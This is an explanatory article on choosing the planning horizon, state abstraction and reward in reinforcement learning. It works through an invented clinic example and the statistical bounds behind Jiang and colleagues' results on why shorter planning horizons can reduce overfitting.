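# Choosing the planning horizon, state representation and reward function in reinforcement learning: the theory of model selection

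## What is being chosen, and why can it not be settled by trial and error?

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent makes a series of decisions and learns from the rewards that follow. Before the agent learns anything, its designer chooses how far ahead it plans, which situations it treats as the same and which reward it tries to collect. Statisticians use the term model selection for making such choices based on the available data. In a simulator, the designer can try many settings and keep the best. But with patients, pupils or a working factory, every trial takes time or money or risks harm, and the designer may have little more than a record of past decisions to work from.

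### The decision problem

Suppose a clinic sees patients with a long-term illness once a month. At each visit the doctor finds the patient either stable or unwell, and prescribes either a gentle or an intensive treatment. The patient later rates the month from 0 to 10. In this example, whose numbers are invented, a stable patient on the gentle treatment reports 6 and stays stable, while an unwell patient on it reports 4 and stays unwell. The intensive treatment has side effects and does not benefit stable patients. An unwell patient who takes it reports 1 for the month, but has an even chance of being stable by the next visit.

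A Markov decision process is the standard mathematical description of such a problem. It has five parts: the states (stable, unwell), the actions (the two treatments), the probability of each next state given the present state and action, the reward for each action in each state, and a discount factor. "Markov" means that the probability of each state at the next visit depends only on the present state and treatment, not on the patient's earlier history. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to every state. Two policies worth comparing are gentle treatment always and intensive treatment whenever the patient is unwell.

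The discount factor, written γ and lying between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. If the rewards at successive visits are r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on, the discounted total is

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The value function of a policy gives the average discounted total reward from each starting state, and an optimal policy has the highest value from every state. With discount factor γ, a reward of 1 at every visit adds up to 1/(1−γ). This sum is called the effective horizon, and it is roughly the number of future visits that matter. For γ = 0.9 it is ten visits. The first ten visits carry about 65% of the total weight and all later visits share the rest, so the horizon is not a sharp cut-off.

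With γ = 0.9, an unwell patient on the gentle policy has a value of 4 × 10 = 40. For the intensive policy, note first that a stable patient is worth 6 × 10 = 60. The value V of an unwell patient is then one month's reward plus the discounted value of whatever comes next:

V = 1 + 0.9 × (½ × 60 + ½ × V),

which gives V ≈ 50.9. Intensive treatment wins comfortably. Repeat the sum with γ = 0.5, an effective horizon of two visits, and the gentle policy comes out ahead, 8 against about 5.3, because most of the benefit arrives too late to count. The switch happens at γ = 0.75.

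### What the problem fixes and what the designer sets

The textbook definition has one discount factor. *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* (Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues, 2015) uses two. The evaluation discount factor is part of the problem definition. It reflects how far into the future the clinic cares about its patients, and it is used to judge policies. The guidance discount factor is the one the planner uses in its calculation, and the designer may set it lower. If the clinic evaluates with 0.9 and the designer plans with 0.5, the planner returns the gentle policy, and each patient who starts out unwell loses about 10.9 points of value. The usual reason for accepting such a loss is that planning far ahead takes more computation. Jiang and colleagues showed that scarce data can be another reason.

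The second choice is the state representation. A real medical record holds more than "stable" or "unwell". With three bands of blood pressure, three of kidney function, four age groups and a note of whether the patient missed doses, there are 3 × 3 × 4 × 2 = 72 states. A state abstraction is a mapping that merges some of these states, so the learner treats them as one. Jiang, Kulesza and Singh (2015), in *Abstraction Selection in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, imagine a domain expert who proposes several such mappings, for instance as lists of features, where states that agree on every listed feature merge. Leaving out age reduces the 72 states to 18. With 1,440 recorded visits, the learner then has an average of 40 examples for each pair of state and treatment, instead of 10.

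Merging can also hide a difference that matters. Suppose the clinic's 0.5 chance of recovery under intensive treatment is an average over two groups. Patients with good kidney function recover with probability 0.9, and those with poor kidney function with probability 0.1. If the representation merges the two groups, the planner uses the average and prescribes intensive treatment to everyone who is unwell. At γ = 0.9, this gives patients with poor kidney function a value of about 33.7, compared with 40 under gentle treatment. More data will not reduce this approximation error, because the representation cannot express a rule that treats the two groups differently. Estimation error comes from having too few examples, and it shrinks as the record grows.

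The third choice is the reward. The designer judges behaviour by the objective reward, which here is the patients' own ratings. The agent plans or trains on an internal reward, which can be different. Suppose the designer must use a guidance discount factor of 0.5 but adds a bonus of five points each time an unwell patient becomes stable. The planner now calculates a value of about 8.7 for the intensive policy and 8 for the gentle one, so it picks the intensive policy, which is the best one at a discount factor of 0.9. The bonus is left out of the evaluation because it is not part of the patients' ratings. A bonus of three points would have been too small to change the planner's choice.

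| | The problem fixes | The designer sets |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of later rewards | evaluation discount factor | guidance discount factor |
| Description of the situation | the full state | state abstraction |
| What counts as good | objective reward | internal reward |

"Fixes" needs qualifying, because somebody at the clinic decided to use patients' ratings and to care about ten visits more than two, and could have decided otherwise. But a designer who changes those decisions to get a better score has only changed how performance is measured.

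### Planning from a log

All these sums used the true probabilities, which nobody at the clinic knows. The clinic instead has logged data, which record the state, the treatment, the rating and the next visit's state for each past visit. The doctors who prescribed those treatments were following some policy of their own, perhaps an unwritten one, called the behaviour policy. Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, point out that an organisation can gather such data from its normal operations without changing how anyone makes decisions. But the behaviour policy determines what the log contains. If the doctors never gave intensive treatment to patients with poor kidney function, even a very long log holds no evidence about how those patients would have fared on it.

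Certainty equivalence is the most direct way to get from a log to a policy. The planner estimates each transition probability by its frequency in the data and each reward by its average, then computes the optimal policy for this estimated model. The method gets its name because the planner acts as though it were certain that the estimate is true (*A View of the Certainty-Equivalence Method for PAC RL*, 2025). A 1996 survey, *Reinforcement Learning*, credits the method to Kumar and Varaiya (1986) and raises serious objections, including that it separates learning from acting at an arbitrary point, and that a policy fixed early may become a poor one, without anybody noticing, if the environment changes. When a log is all there is, the first objection matters much less, because learning has to stop where the log ends, but the second still holds. In the abstraction paper, Jiang and colleagues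 assumed certainty equivalence so that they could leave the choice of learning algorithm out of the analysis and study only the choice of abstraction.

The method can go wrong in a very ordinary way. Suppose the log contains four unwell patients who received the intensive treatment, and none of them recovered. With a true recovery chance of one half this happens one time in sixteen. The planner estimates the chance at zero and prescribes gentle treatment for good. To measure the damage, Jiang and colleagues define the planning loss. Write π\* for the optimal policy and π̂ for the policy the planner computed. Then

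planning loss = the largest value, over all starting states s, of |V^π\*(s) − V^π̂(s)|,

where both values refer to the true environment and the evaluation discount factor, whatever model and guidance discount factor went into the planning. From the stable state the unlucky planner loses nothing and from the unwell state it loses 10.9, so the planning loss is 10.9. A planner with a perfect model and a guidance discount factor of 0.5 has exactly the same loss. The definition puts bad luck in the data and a bad design choice on one scale, and this is what makes it possible to trade one against the other.

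### What a search would cost

Suppose the designer is considering five horizons, five representations and five internal rewards. The safe way to choose by trial and error is to test all 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 combinations, because the choices interact. For example, the five-point bonus corrects a planner at γ = 0.5, but a planner at γ = 0.9 needs no correction. Testing one list at a time would take far fewer tests but could miss such interactions.

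Running each combination once is not enough either, since a setting can look good because of a lucky random seed (the number that starts a program's sequence of random draws). Wu (2024), in MIT lecture slides on evaluation, says reinforcement learning is highly sensitive to the seed. Five seeds for each combination bring the total to 625 runs, and ten bring it to 1,250. If one run at the clinic involves 200 patients with ten visits each, the 625-run search takes 125,000 patients and 1.25 million visits. Most of those patients would be treated under settings that the designer later discards.

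Hakhverdyan (2024) observes in *Accounting for Hyperparameter Tuning in Online Reinforcement Learning* that researchers in online reinforcement learning, where the agent learns while it acts, mostly tune their hyperparameters (the settings a designer fixes before learning begins) in a separate phase beforehand and do not count the interaction this uses. Hakhverdyan considers the practice reasonable for finding out what an algorithm can do at its best. However, the results give little idea of how much interaction somebody would need if they had to tune the same algorithm on the real system.

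The omission does little harm in a simulator, where six hundred runs of a board game take only computer time and can run in parallel. Jiang and Xie even describe most empirical work in the field as a computational task, where the aim is to find a good policy with a given amount of computation. The omission also does little harm where a program can check the result automatically, as with code that must pass tests or a proof in a formal language, because a failed attempt uses electricity but hurts nobody.

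Clinical trials, online education and recommendation systems are different because, as Jiang and Xie put it, people are part of the environment. An accurate simulator would have to reproduce a patient's biology or a student's psychology, which is hard to do. Without one, an online algorithm has to try the decisions it is programmed to rate as promising on real patients or students, and its worst decisions tend to come early, when it has the least data. For industrial plants, *No More Pesky Hyperparameters* explains that testing settings directly on robots and control systems is expensive, dangerous and slow. The operators of a water treatment plant, for example, are unlikely to allow 625 controllers to be tested on it.

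The designer could build a simulator from the log and run the search inside it, and *No More Pesky Hyperparameters* proposes a version of this. But any flaw in the log carries over to the simulator. If it were built from the four unlucky patients, intensive treatment would never work in it, and all 625 runs would give the same wrong answer. The designer also can't just set aside part of the log as a test, as people do in supervised learning, because the log records what followed the doctors' choices, not what would have followed a candidate's choices. *Model Selection for Off-policy Evaluation* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) calls such validation a long-standing problem for learning from logged data.

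### Where the question comes from

Researchers had long studied horizons, abstractions and rewards separately. Nan Jiang, who took his doctorate at the University of Michigan under Satinder Singh, did the most to treat them as one problem of model selection. His paper on planning horizons, written with Alex Kulesza, Singh and Richard Lewis, won the best paper award at a conference on autonomous agents in May 2015, and his paper on abstractions appeared the same year. He then published a 2016 paper with Singh and Ambuj Tewari on the features of a decision process that limit the loss from shallow planning, and a 2017 paper with Kareem Amin and Singh on inferring a person's reward over a series of tasks. The Mathematics Genealogy Project dates his dissertation, *A Theory of Model Selection in Reinforcement Learning*, to 2017.

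The two 2015 papers state the goal in nearly the same form. The best guidance discount factor is the value between zero and the evaluation discount factor that minimizes the planning loss, and the best abstraction is the candidate whose certainty-equivalent policy has the smallest loss. Both definitions are exact, but a designer cannot apply them directly because computing the loss requires knowing the true environment, and a designer who knew it would not need the logged data. In the abstraction paper, Jiang and colleagues therefore use an upper bound on the loss. One part of the bound depends on how faithful the abstraction is, and the other on how much data there is for each merged state.

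## Which mathematical tools turn a design choice into a bound on lost reward?

A designer who cannot compute the planning loss can often still prove an upper bound on it. The proof uses the number of examples in the log to bound the error in the estimated probabilities, then uses that bound to limit the error in the planner's values, and finally the reward that the planner's policy can lose. The theory of horizons, abstractions and rewards uses the same few tools for these steps. Theorists usually scale rewards to lie between 0 and 1, so no value can exceed 1/(1−γ). The formulas below do the same, except where they use the clinic's ratings from 0 to 10.

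### Hoeffding's inequality and the union bound

Take n independent measurements, each between 0 and b, and average them. Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of error for the average. With probability at least 1−δ,

|average − true mean| ≤ b √( ln(2/δ) / (2n) ),

where δ is the chance of failure that the designer accepts. The inequality holds because independent errors tend to cancel, and a large deviation needs many of them to point the same way. For the four unlucky patients in the clinic's log, with δ = 0.05, the margin is 0.68. Their record of no recoveries is therefore compatible with a true recovery chance of one half. With 100 patients the margin would be 0.14.

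This bound covers a single average, chosen before seeing the data. A designer who compares k candidates needs all k margins to hold at once, since otherwise the winner may just be the candidate with the luckiest error. By the union bound, the chance of at least one failure is no more than the sum of the separate chances. If each candidate has a failure chance of δ/k, the total stays at δ, and the formula changes only from ln(2/δ) to ln(2k/δ). Because k is inside a logarithm, the margin grows slowly as candidates are added. With 100 measurements of each candidate, it is 0.14 for one candidate, 0.21 for 125 and 0.30 for a million.

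Planning is also a comparison of this kind, because the planner uses the data to pick its policy. A clinic with 72 states and two treatments has 2⁷² possible policies, but the logarithm of that number is only about 50. To prove the horizon bound, Jiang and colleagues apply Hoeffding's inequality to each combination of state, action and policy, then take the union bound over all of them. Jiang and Xie describe the same inequality as the foundation of supervised learning, where every candidate can be tested on held-out examples. However, a log provides no such test for a policy that the doctors did not follow.

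### Contraction: from a one-step error to an error in value

The Q-function, written Q(s,a), is the discounted total reward from taking action a in state s and following a given policy afterwards. For the optimal policy it is written Q\*. The Bellman operator, named after Richard Bellman, takes any guess at Q\* and updates it by looking one step ahead:

(BQ)(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ × the average, over next states s′, of the largest Q(s′,a′).

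The update leaves Q\* unchanged, and no other function has this property. The reason is that the operator is a contraction, as Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, explain in a short proof. With ‖·‖ for the largest absolute value over all states and actions,

‖BQ₁ − BQ₂‖ ≤ γ ‖Q₁ − Q₂‖.

The reward is the same in both updates, so it cancels. Choosing the best next action and averaging over next states cannot widen the largest gap, and multiplying by γ narrows it. A planner that knows the model can therefore start from any guess and repeat the update until the error is small. In the clinic, at γ = 0.9, a planner that starts from zero has an error of up to 60 points, and 41 updates bring it below 1.

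Contraction also gives a way to check a value function without knowing the true values. Let Q₁ be the function that an operator B₁ leaves unchanged, and let Q₂ be any other function. Then

‖Q₁ − Q₂‖ ≤ ‖B₁Q₁ − B₁Q₂‖ + ‖B₁Q₂ − Q₂‖ ≤ γ ‖Q₁ − Q₂‖ + ‖B₁Q₂ − Q₂‖,

and collecting the terms in ‖Q₁ − Q₂‖ gives

‖Q₁ − Q₂‖ ≤ ‖B₁Q₂ − Q₂‖ / (1−γ).

The numerator is the Bellman residual of Q₂, the difference between Q₂ and its one-step update. If this residual is small everywhere, Q₂ must be close to Q₁.

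This bound can be loose, as it is for the planner with four failures in its data. Its estimate of the value of intensive treatment for an unwell patient is 1 + 0.9 × 40 = 37. One update with the true recovery chance gives 1 + 0.9 × (½ × 60 + ½ × 40) = 46, so the residual is 9 and the bound is 9/(1 − 0.9) = 90. The actual error is 13.9. The bound is larger because dividing by 1−γ allows for the same mistake at every visit forever, whereas in this example a patient who recovers stays well and the mistake stops. Calculating the residual also required the true recovery chance, which a designer with only a log would have to estimate.

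### The simulation lemma

Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh introduced the simulation lemma in 2002, in work on exploration. It bounds the error in a policy's value when someone computes that value in an inaccurate model. Let ε_R be the largest error in any reward and ε_T the largest error in the transition probabilities, in the L1 norm. This norm adds up the absolute errors over all possible next states, so an estimated recovery chance of 0.505 in place of 0.5 is an L1 error of 0.01. In the form that Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, state and prove, every policy π and state s satisfy

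|V^π(s) − V̂^π(s)| ≤ ε_R/(1−γ) + γε_T / (2(1−γ)²),

where V is the value in the true environment and V̂ the value in the model.

The factor 1/(1−γ) is squared because a long horizon has two effects. An L1 error of 0.01 sends 0.005 of the probability to the wrong next state. Two states can differ in value by as much as 1/(1−γ), so a longer horizon increases the value that can be lost at each wrong transition. The same error can also recur at every later step, which adds the second factor of 1/(1−γ).

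With exact rewards and a transition error of 0.01, the value error is at most 0.45 out of a possible 10 at γ = 0.9, and at most 49.5 out of a possible 100 at γ = 0.99. The model is equally accurate in both cases, but the bound rises from under 5% of the largest possible value to almost half of it. Even an error of 0.01 requires a lot of data. With two possible next states, guaranteeing it at δ = 0.05 using Hoeffding's inequality takes about 74,000 recorded visits to a single pair of state and treatment.

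Lobel and Parr found that part of this pessimism comes from the proof. The usual argument adds a new 0.005 of misplaced probability at every step without any limit, so that eventually more than all of the probability has gone astray. They instead followed how much the true and estimated distributions still overlap, which is at least (1−ε_T/2)^t after t steps. Their bound is

1/(1−γ) − (1−ε_R) / (1−γ(1−ε_T/2)),

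and they constructed a pair of environments that reaches it exactly, so nobody can improve it without further assumptions.

| Discount factor | Transition error | Largest possible value | Original lemma | Lobel and Parr |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 10 | 0.45 | 0.43 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 10 | 4.5 | 3.1 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 100 | 49.5 | 33.1 |
| 0.99 | 0.1 | 100 | 495 | 83.2 |

In their worst case, a state in the true environment gives a reward of 1 at every step forever, but in the model each step has a small chance, ε_T/2, of leading to a state that gives no reward. This changes the computed value in the same way as lowering the discount factor. With γ = 0.99 and ε_T = 0.01, the model behaves as if the discount factor were 0.985, which shortens the effective horizon from 100 steps to 67.

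### From wrong values to wrong decisions

The simulation lemma compares one policy in two models. The planning loss compares the optimal policy π\* with the planner's policy π̂ in the true environment, and a little algebra connects the two comparisons:

V^π\* − V^π̂ = (V^π\* − V̂^π\*) + (V̂^π\* − V̂^π̂) + (V̂^π̂ − V^π̂).

The middle bracket cannot be positive, because π̂ is the best policy in the model. Each outer bracket is the value error of one policy, so the planning loss is at most twice the largest value error. For a transition error of 0.01, the loss is at most 0.9 out of 10 at γ = 0.9, provided the planner uses the evaluation discount factor. At γ = 0.99, the original lemma gives a bound of 99 out of 100, which is almost no guarantee.

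The loss can be larger when the planner has an approximate Q-function but no model. Suppose every entry is within ε of Q\*, and the planner always takes the action with the highest estimate. The estimate may be ε too high for a poor action and ε too low for the best one, so a single decision can lose 2ε. Over the whole horizon the loss can reach 2ε/(1−γ), so a value function that looks accurate can still guarantee very little about the resulting policy. Agarwal, Kakade and Yang (2019), in *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model is Minimax Optimal*, trace this extra factor of the horizon to a 1994 paper by Singh and Yee.

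An inaccurate model can still lose no reward, so these bounds do not work in reverse. If the clinic's planner estimates the recovery chance at 0.3, it values an unwell patient at 46.5 instead of the true 50.9, but it still prescribes intensive treatment and loses no reward. Any estimate above one in six leads to the right prescription. A designer who ranks candidates by how accurately they predict value may therefore reject one that would make every decision correctly.

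### Approximation error and estimation error

The model that the chosen representation would produce with unlimited data lets us measure approximation error and estimation error separately. Approximation error is the distance from the true environment to this model, and estimation error is the distance from this model to the one estimated from the actual log. By the triangle inequality, the total error is at most their sum.

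Suppose unwell patients recover under intensive treatment with probability 0.55 if their kidney function is good and 0.45 if it is poor. Merging the two groups, if they are equally large, gives a recovery probability of 0.5, which is off by 0.05 for each group. This is the approximation error. With ten recorded visits per group, Hoeffding's margin for each estimate is 0.43 if the groups stay separate and 0.30 if they are merged and share twenty visits. Adding the approximation error brings the merged total to 0.35, so merging gives the better guarantee. With 100 visits per group, the totals are 0.136 for separate groups and 0.146 for merged ones, so keeping them separate is better. If the true probabilities were 0.9 and 0.1, the approximation error would be 0.4, and separate groups would have the better guarantee even with ten visits each.

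The designer can calculate the estimation part from the number of visits, but not the approximation part, which depends on the true environment. The abstraction bound of Jiang and colleagues adds two such parts and multiplies the sum by 2/(1−γ)². Their horizon bound also has two parts, the loss from short-sighted planning, which would remain even with a perfect model, and the loss from having finite data.

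### Rademacher complexity

Counting candidates with the union bound is crude, because two policies that behave almost identically count as two. Rademacher complexity measures how flexible a set of functions is on the actual data. Take data points x₁ to xₙ, toss a fair coin for each to get a random sign σᵢ of +1 or −1, and find the function f in the set F that agrees with the signs best. The complexity is the average result over many tosses:

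R(F) = average over signs of [ the largest value, over f in F, of (1/n) Σ σᵢ f(xᵢ) ].

Random signs contain nothing to learn, so a set of functions that matches them well can also match chance patterns in real data. Suppose each function assigns 0 or 1 to each patient. If the set contains only "0 for everyone" and "1 for everyone", its complexity is 0.19 for four patients and 0.04 for 100. If it contains every possible pattern of zeros and ones, its complexity stays at 0.5 no matter how many patients are added.

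For functions with values between 0 and b, the complexity bounds the gap between averages in the data and true averages. With probability at least 1−δ, the gap for every function in the set is at most

2R(F) + 3b √( ln(4/δ) / (2n) ).

Jiang and colleagues used Rademacher complexity in a second version of their horizon bound, because the version that counts policies assumes the rewards are known exactly. Each function in their set corresponds to a policy and returns the observed reward plus the discounted value of the next state under that policy. They could not average over all 2ⁿ sign patterns, so they sampled patterns at random and found 100 draws sufficient. Computing these functions requires the policies' true values, which the researchers knew because they had generated the environments themselves. A clinic with only logged data would not know these values.

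### Oracle inequalities

The bounds above each apply to a single candidate, but a designer choosing among several needs a guarantee about the choice. An oracle inequality provides one by bounding how much worse the choice is than that of an "oracle", an imaginary adviser who knows which candidate is best. In the simplest case, the designer estimates every candidate's value to within e and picks the candidate with the highest estimate. That estimate is at least as high as the estimate for the truly best candidate, and each of the two can be off by e, so the chosen candidate's true value is within 2e of the best. For 125 candidates with values between 0 and 1 and 100 independent measurements of each, Hoeffding's inequality and the union bound give a loss of at most 0.41 compared with the oracle, with about 95% probability.

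In general such results have the form

loss of the selected candidate ≤ C × (loss of the best candidate) + a remainder that shrinks with more data.

An oracle inequality gives a weak guarantee when C is large. For choosing between two abstractions, Jiang and colleagues prove a result in which C is about (3−γ)/(1−γ), which is 21 at γ = 0.9 and 201 at γ = 0.99. Their result also uses the upper bound on the better candidate's loss as the comparison, not its actual loss. Any oracle inequality is relative to the list of candidates, so if the expert proposed only poor abstractions, the selected one will be poor too.

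### Minimax lower bounds

An upper bound may be large because the method is bad, because the problem is hard or because the proof is loose. A minimax lower bound helps to tell these apart by showing that any method needs at least a certain amount of data to succeed on every problem of a given size. To prove one, theorists construct a family of environments so alike that a small sample cannot distinguish them, although their best policies differ. Any method given only that sample will fail in at least one of them.

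The standard setting is a generative model, a simulator that returns a random next state for any state and action on request. It removes the problem of coverage, so the results describe the best case for a designer with a log. With |S| states and |A| actions, the number of samples needed to find a policy within ε of optimal is, apart from constants and logarithms,

|S||A| / ((1−γ)³ε²).

*On the Sample Complexity of Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model* (Azar, Munos and Kappen, 2012) proves matching upper and lower bounds at this rate for estimating the optimal Q-function. Combining Hoeffding's inequality with the accumulation of errors over the horizon would give a fourth power of 1/(1−γ). The improvement comes from a tighter bound on the variance. Hoeffding's inequality allows the value of the next state to vary over its full range at every step, but the total discounted reward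 must stay within that same range, so the variance cannot be at its maximum at every step.

Finding a good policy was harder to analyse than estimating values. Azar and colleagues extended the result to policies in 2013, but only for samples of at least about |S|²|A|, the number of transition probabilities in the model. Agarwal and colleagues then proved that certainty equivalence attains the optimal rate, up to a logarithm, with far fewer samples, so the earlier, worse results for certainty equivalence came from the analysis rather than the method. At the clinic with 72 states and two treatments, there are 10,368 probabilities to estimate, but the planner can find a good policy before it has a good estimate of most of them. It only needs the average value of the next state for each pair of state and treatment, and errors in individual probabilities partly cancel in that average.

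Zurek and Chen (2026), in *Bellman Residual Bracketing*, removed the remaining logarithmic gap for samplers that fix the number of draws in advance, and their result covers every level of accuracy. They also report gaps in the 2013 proof of the lower bound and give a new proof. The cubic dependence on the horizon does not rely on the 2013 proof, because Feng and colleagues established it separately in 2020, with a smaller logarithmic term.

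Theorists can use matching bounds to rank procedures. Chen and colleagues report that methods that estimate a model reach the optimal rate whether the data come from a generative model, live interaction or logs. Standard variants of Q-learning, which updates values without building a model, need more data than the optimum in some cases. By the same formula, a horizon ten times longer requires a thousand times as much data for the same ε, or ten times as much if the designer accepts a loss that grows in proportion to the largest possible value. Jiang and Xie warn against treating everything except ε in such formulas as a constant, as is common in neighbouring fields, because the horizon can matter far more.

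Worst-case bounds can also show the direction of a trade-off. If one part of a bound rises with the guidance discount factor and the other falls, an intermediate value may be best, and more data should raise that value. However, the true loss may have its minimum at a different value, or have no intermediate minimum, so an experiment is needed to find out.

The bounds rarely give a number that a designer could use. For example, a designer with ten states, three actions, γ = 0.9 and δ = 0.05 might want a policy within 0.185 of optimal, where the largest possible value is 10. Zurek and Chen's lower bound shows that 53 samples are too few for some environment of this size, while their upper bound shows that about 11 billion are enough for every environment of this size. The two bounds match "up to constant factors", but nearly all of the gap comes from those constants, which Zurek and Chen did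 not try to optimize.

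## Why can planning less far ahead produce a better policy?

A planner can gain reward by using a guidance discount factor below the evaluation discount factor if its model is estimated from data, but not if the model is perfect. In 2015 Jiang and colleagues explained the gain as protection against overfitting, which means fitting chance patterns in a dataset that do not recur in new data.

In the clinic example, patients with poor kidney function recover under intensive treatment with probability 0.1, so the gentle treatment is right for them. If the log contains four such patients who received the intensive treatment, there is a 34% chance that at least one of them recovered. If one did, the estimated recovery probability is at least 0.25, and a planner with γ = 0.9 prescribes intensive treatment to the whole group, which lowers the value for each unwell patient by 6.3 points.

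A planner with γ = 0.5 cannot make this mistake, whatever the log contains. Even if the intensive treatment cured every patient at once, its value would be 1 + 0.5 × 12 = 7, which is less than the gentle treatment's 8. No recovery chance can justify the intensive treatment unless γ is at least 0.6. But the planner with γ = 0.5 also withholds the intensive treatment from patients with good kidney function, who recover with probability 0.9 and lose 14.5 points each without it.

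### How the horizon limits the set of policies

In supervised learning, a program searches a class of models for the one that best fits the training data, and the designer prevents overfitting by keeping the class small when data are scarce. Jiang and colleagues drew an analogy between this process and planning. The training data correspond to the samples used to estimate the transition probabilities, the model class to the set of policies that could turn out to be optimal, and the search for the best fit to certainty equivalence. To complete the analogy, they had to show that the guidance discount factor controls the size of this set of policies.

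Fix the states, the actions and the reward function, and let the transition probabilities vary freely. Let Π(γ) be the set of policies that are optimal at discount factor γ under at least one transition function. Jiang and colleagues' Theorem 1 has three parts:

- Π(0) contains exactly one policy, provided that no state has a tie for the highest immediate reward.
- If γ ≤ γ′, every policy in Π(γ) is also in Π(γ′).
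- For some γ below 1, Π(γ) contains at least |A|^(|S|−2) policies, provided that the highest reward is not available in every state.

At γ = 0 only the current reward counts, so the best policy takes the action with the highest reward, whatever the transition probabilities are.

The proof of the second part slows the environment down. Take a policy that is optimal at γ under some transition function T. Now add a self-loop to every state: at each step, the state stays the same with probability α and otherwise changes according to T. With

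α = (1 − γ/γ′) / (1 − γ),

the value of every policy at γ′ in the slower environment equals its value at γ in the original one, multiplied by (1−γ)/(1−γ′). The multiplier is the same for all policies, so their ranking does not change, and the policy that was best at γ is also best at γ′ in the slower environment. For γ = 0.5 and γ′ = 0.9, α is 8/9. At the clinic, this slowing reduces the average recovery chance from one half to one in eighteen per visit. An unwell patient is then worth 40 under the gentle policy and 26.7 under the intensive one, exactly five times the values of 8 and 5.3 at γ = 0.5.

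For the third part, Jiang and colleagues built an environment around an almost arbitrary policy. They picked the state with the highest reward and another state whose best reward is lower, and made both impossible to leave. In every other state, the policy's action leads to the better of these two states and any other action leads to the worse one. As γ approaches 1, the permanent difference in reward outweighs any immediate one, so the policy is optimal. The exponent is |S|−2 because the construction fixes the action in only two states. With two actions, at least a quarter of all policies can be made optimal this way, or 256 out of 1,024 when there are ten states.

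All of this requires the reward to stay fixed. If the reward could vary along with the transitions, one could make any policy optimal at any γ by rewarding the actions it takes, so a short horizon would not exclude any policies.

Theorem 1 doesn't establish whether the set grows gradually or jumps at some value of γ. A jump would make γ a poor control, since the designer could choose only between a tiny class and a huge one. To test this, Arumugam, Abel and colleagues (2018), in *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, drew random transition functions for ten states and two actions, and collected the optimal policies until 5,000 draws in a row produced nothing new. The count grew gradually, and the curve they fitted rises from one policy at γ = 0 to about 20 at γ = 0.99. This must undercount the full set, because for rewards like theirs the construction above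 almost always yields at least 256 policies at γ = 0.99, but random draws rarely produce such extreme environments. The estimate therefore describes the policies that are optimal in typical environments, which is arguably more useful in practice.

### Two terms that pull in opposite directions

Theorem 2 turns the size of the set into a bound on the planning loss. Suppose that rewards lie between 0 and Rmax, that the planner knows them exactly, and that it has n samples of the next state for every pair of state and action. Then with probability at least 1−δ,

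planning loss ≤ (γ_eval − γ)Rmax / ((1−γ_eval)(1−γ)) + (2Rmax / (1−γ)²) √( ln(2|S||A||Π(γ)|/δ) / (2n) ),

where γ_eval is the evaluation discount factor and γ the guidance discount factor.

The first term bounds the loss from planning less far ahead. It equals Rmax/(1−γ_eval) − Rmax/(1−γ), the most that any policy's value can fall when the discount factor drops from γ_eval to γ. It shrinks to zero as γ approaches γ_eval and does not depend on the amount of data. The bound is very loose because it counts every reward that the shorter horizon leaves out as lost. In the clinic example, with ratings up to 10, planning with a discount factor of 0.5 instead of 0.9 gives a first term of 80, while the actual loss is 10.9.

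The second term comes from having finite data. After the first step of the proof, the remaining loss is that of a planner that uses γ throughout. Hoeffding's inequality, the union bound and contraction limit this loss. The union bound needs to cover only the policies in Π(γ), which include both the best policy at γ in the true environment and the planner's own policy, because each is optimal for the same reward under some transition function.

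This estimation term grows with γ. As in the simulation lemma, a longer horizon makes each error more harmful and repeats it over more steps. It also increases the number of candidate policies, and so the chance that one looks best only because of an error in its favor.

The number of policies has little effect on the bound. For ten states, two actions and δ = 0.05, increasing the number from one to all 1,024 multiplies the estimation term by only 1.4, because the count is inside both a logarithm and a square root. Raising γ from 0 to 0.99 multiplies the factor 1/(1−γ)² by 10,000. When data are scarce, the bound would therefore be lower for short horizons even if Π(γ) always contained every policy. Theorem 1 shows that a short horizon restricts the planner's choice, but most of the trade-off in Theorem 2 comes from the accumulation of errors.

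The estimation term is also not tight, because Agarwal and colleagues proved a rate for certainty equivalence that does not depend on the number of policies and scales with the horizon to the power 3/2 instead of 2.

### When the reward is unknown

Theorem 3, the Rademacher version of the bound for a planner that must also estimate the rewards, has the same first term. Its estimation term is

(2 / (1−γ)) × ( 2R + (3Rmax / (1−γ)) √( ln(4|S||A|/δ) / (2n) ) ),

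where R is the largest complexity over all pairs of state and action. The set of functions behind R covers every policy, including those outside Π(γ), so a short horizon no longer helps by excluding policies. It can still help by making the functions less variable, because they give less weight to the next state's value, and at low γ the policies' values differ less.

The trade-off follows from this bound only if the estimation term rises with γ. The part with the square root clearly does. For the complexity R, Jiang and colleagues left a formal proof to future work and relied on an experiment. They computed R in 10,000 random environments with 2, 5, 10 or 20 samples per pair, and on average it rose with γ at each sample size.

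This bound uses a finer measure of complexity, but it can be looser than the one that counts policies because it covers unknown rewards. With ten states, two actions and δ = 0.05, the square-root part of Theorem 3 alone is more than twice the entire estimation term of Theorem 2 at any sample size, even if R were zero.

### What the bound amounts to in numbers

Theorem 2 becomes easier to read with effective horizons in place of discount factors. Set Rmax = 1 and write H = 1/(1−γ_eval) for the evaluation horizon and h = 1/(1−γ) for the planner's. The bound is then

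H − h + ch², where c = 2√( ln(2|S||A||Π(γ)|/δ) / (2n) ).

Each extra planning step reduces the first part by 1 but increases ch² by more than the previous step did. If we treat the number of policies as constant, the two effects balance at h = 1/(2c). Since c is proportional to 1/√n, four times as much data doubles the best horizon.

One example has ten states, two actions, γ_eval = 0.99 and δ = 0.05, and allows for all 2¹⁰ policies. No policy's value can exceed 100, so a bound of 100 is useless.

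| Samples per state-action pair | γ with the smallest bound | Bound at that γ | Bound at γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 99.5 | 5,218 |
| 1,000 | 0.67 | 98.5 | 1,650 |
| 10,000 | 0.896 | 95.2 | 522 |
| 100,000 | 0.967 | 84.8 | 165 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.990 | 52.1 | 52.2 |

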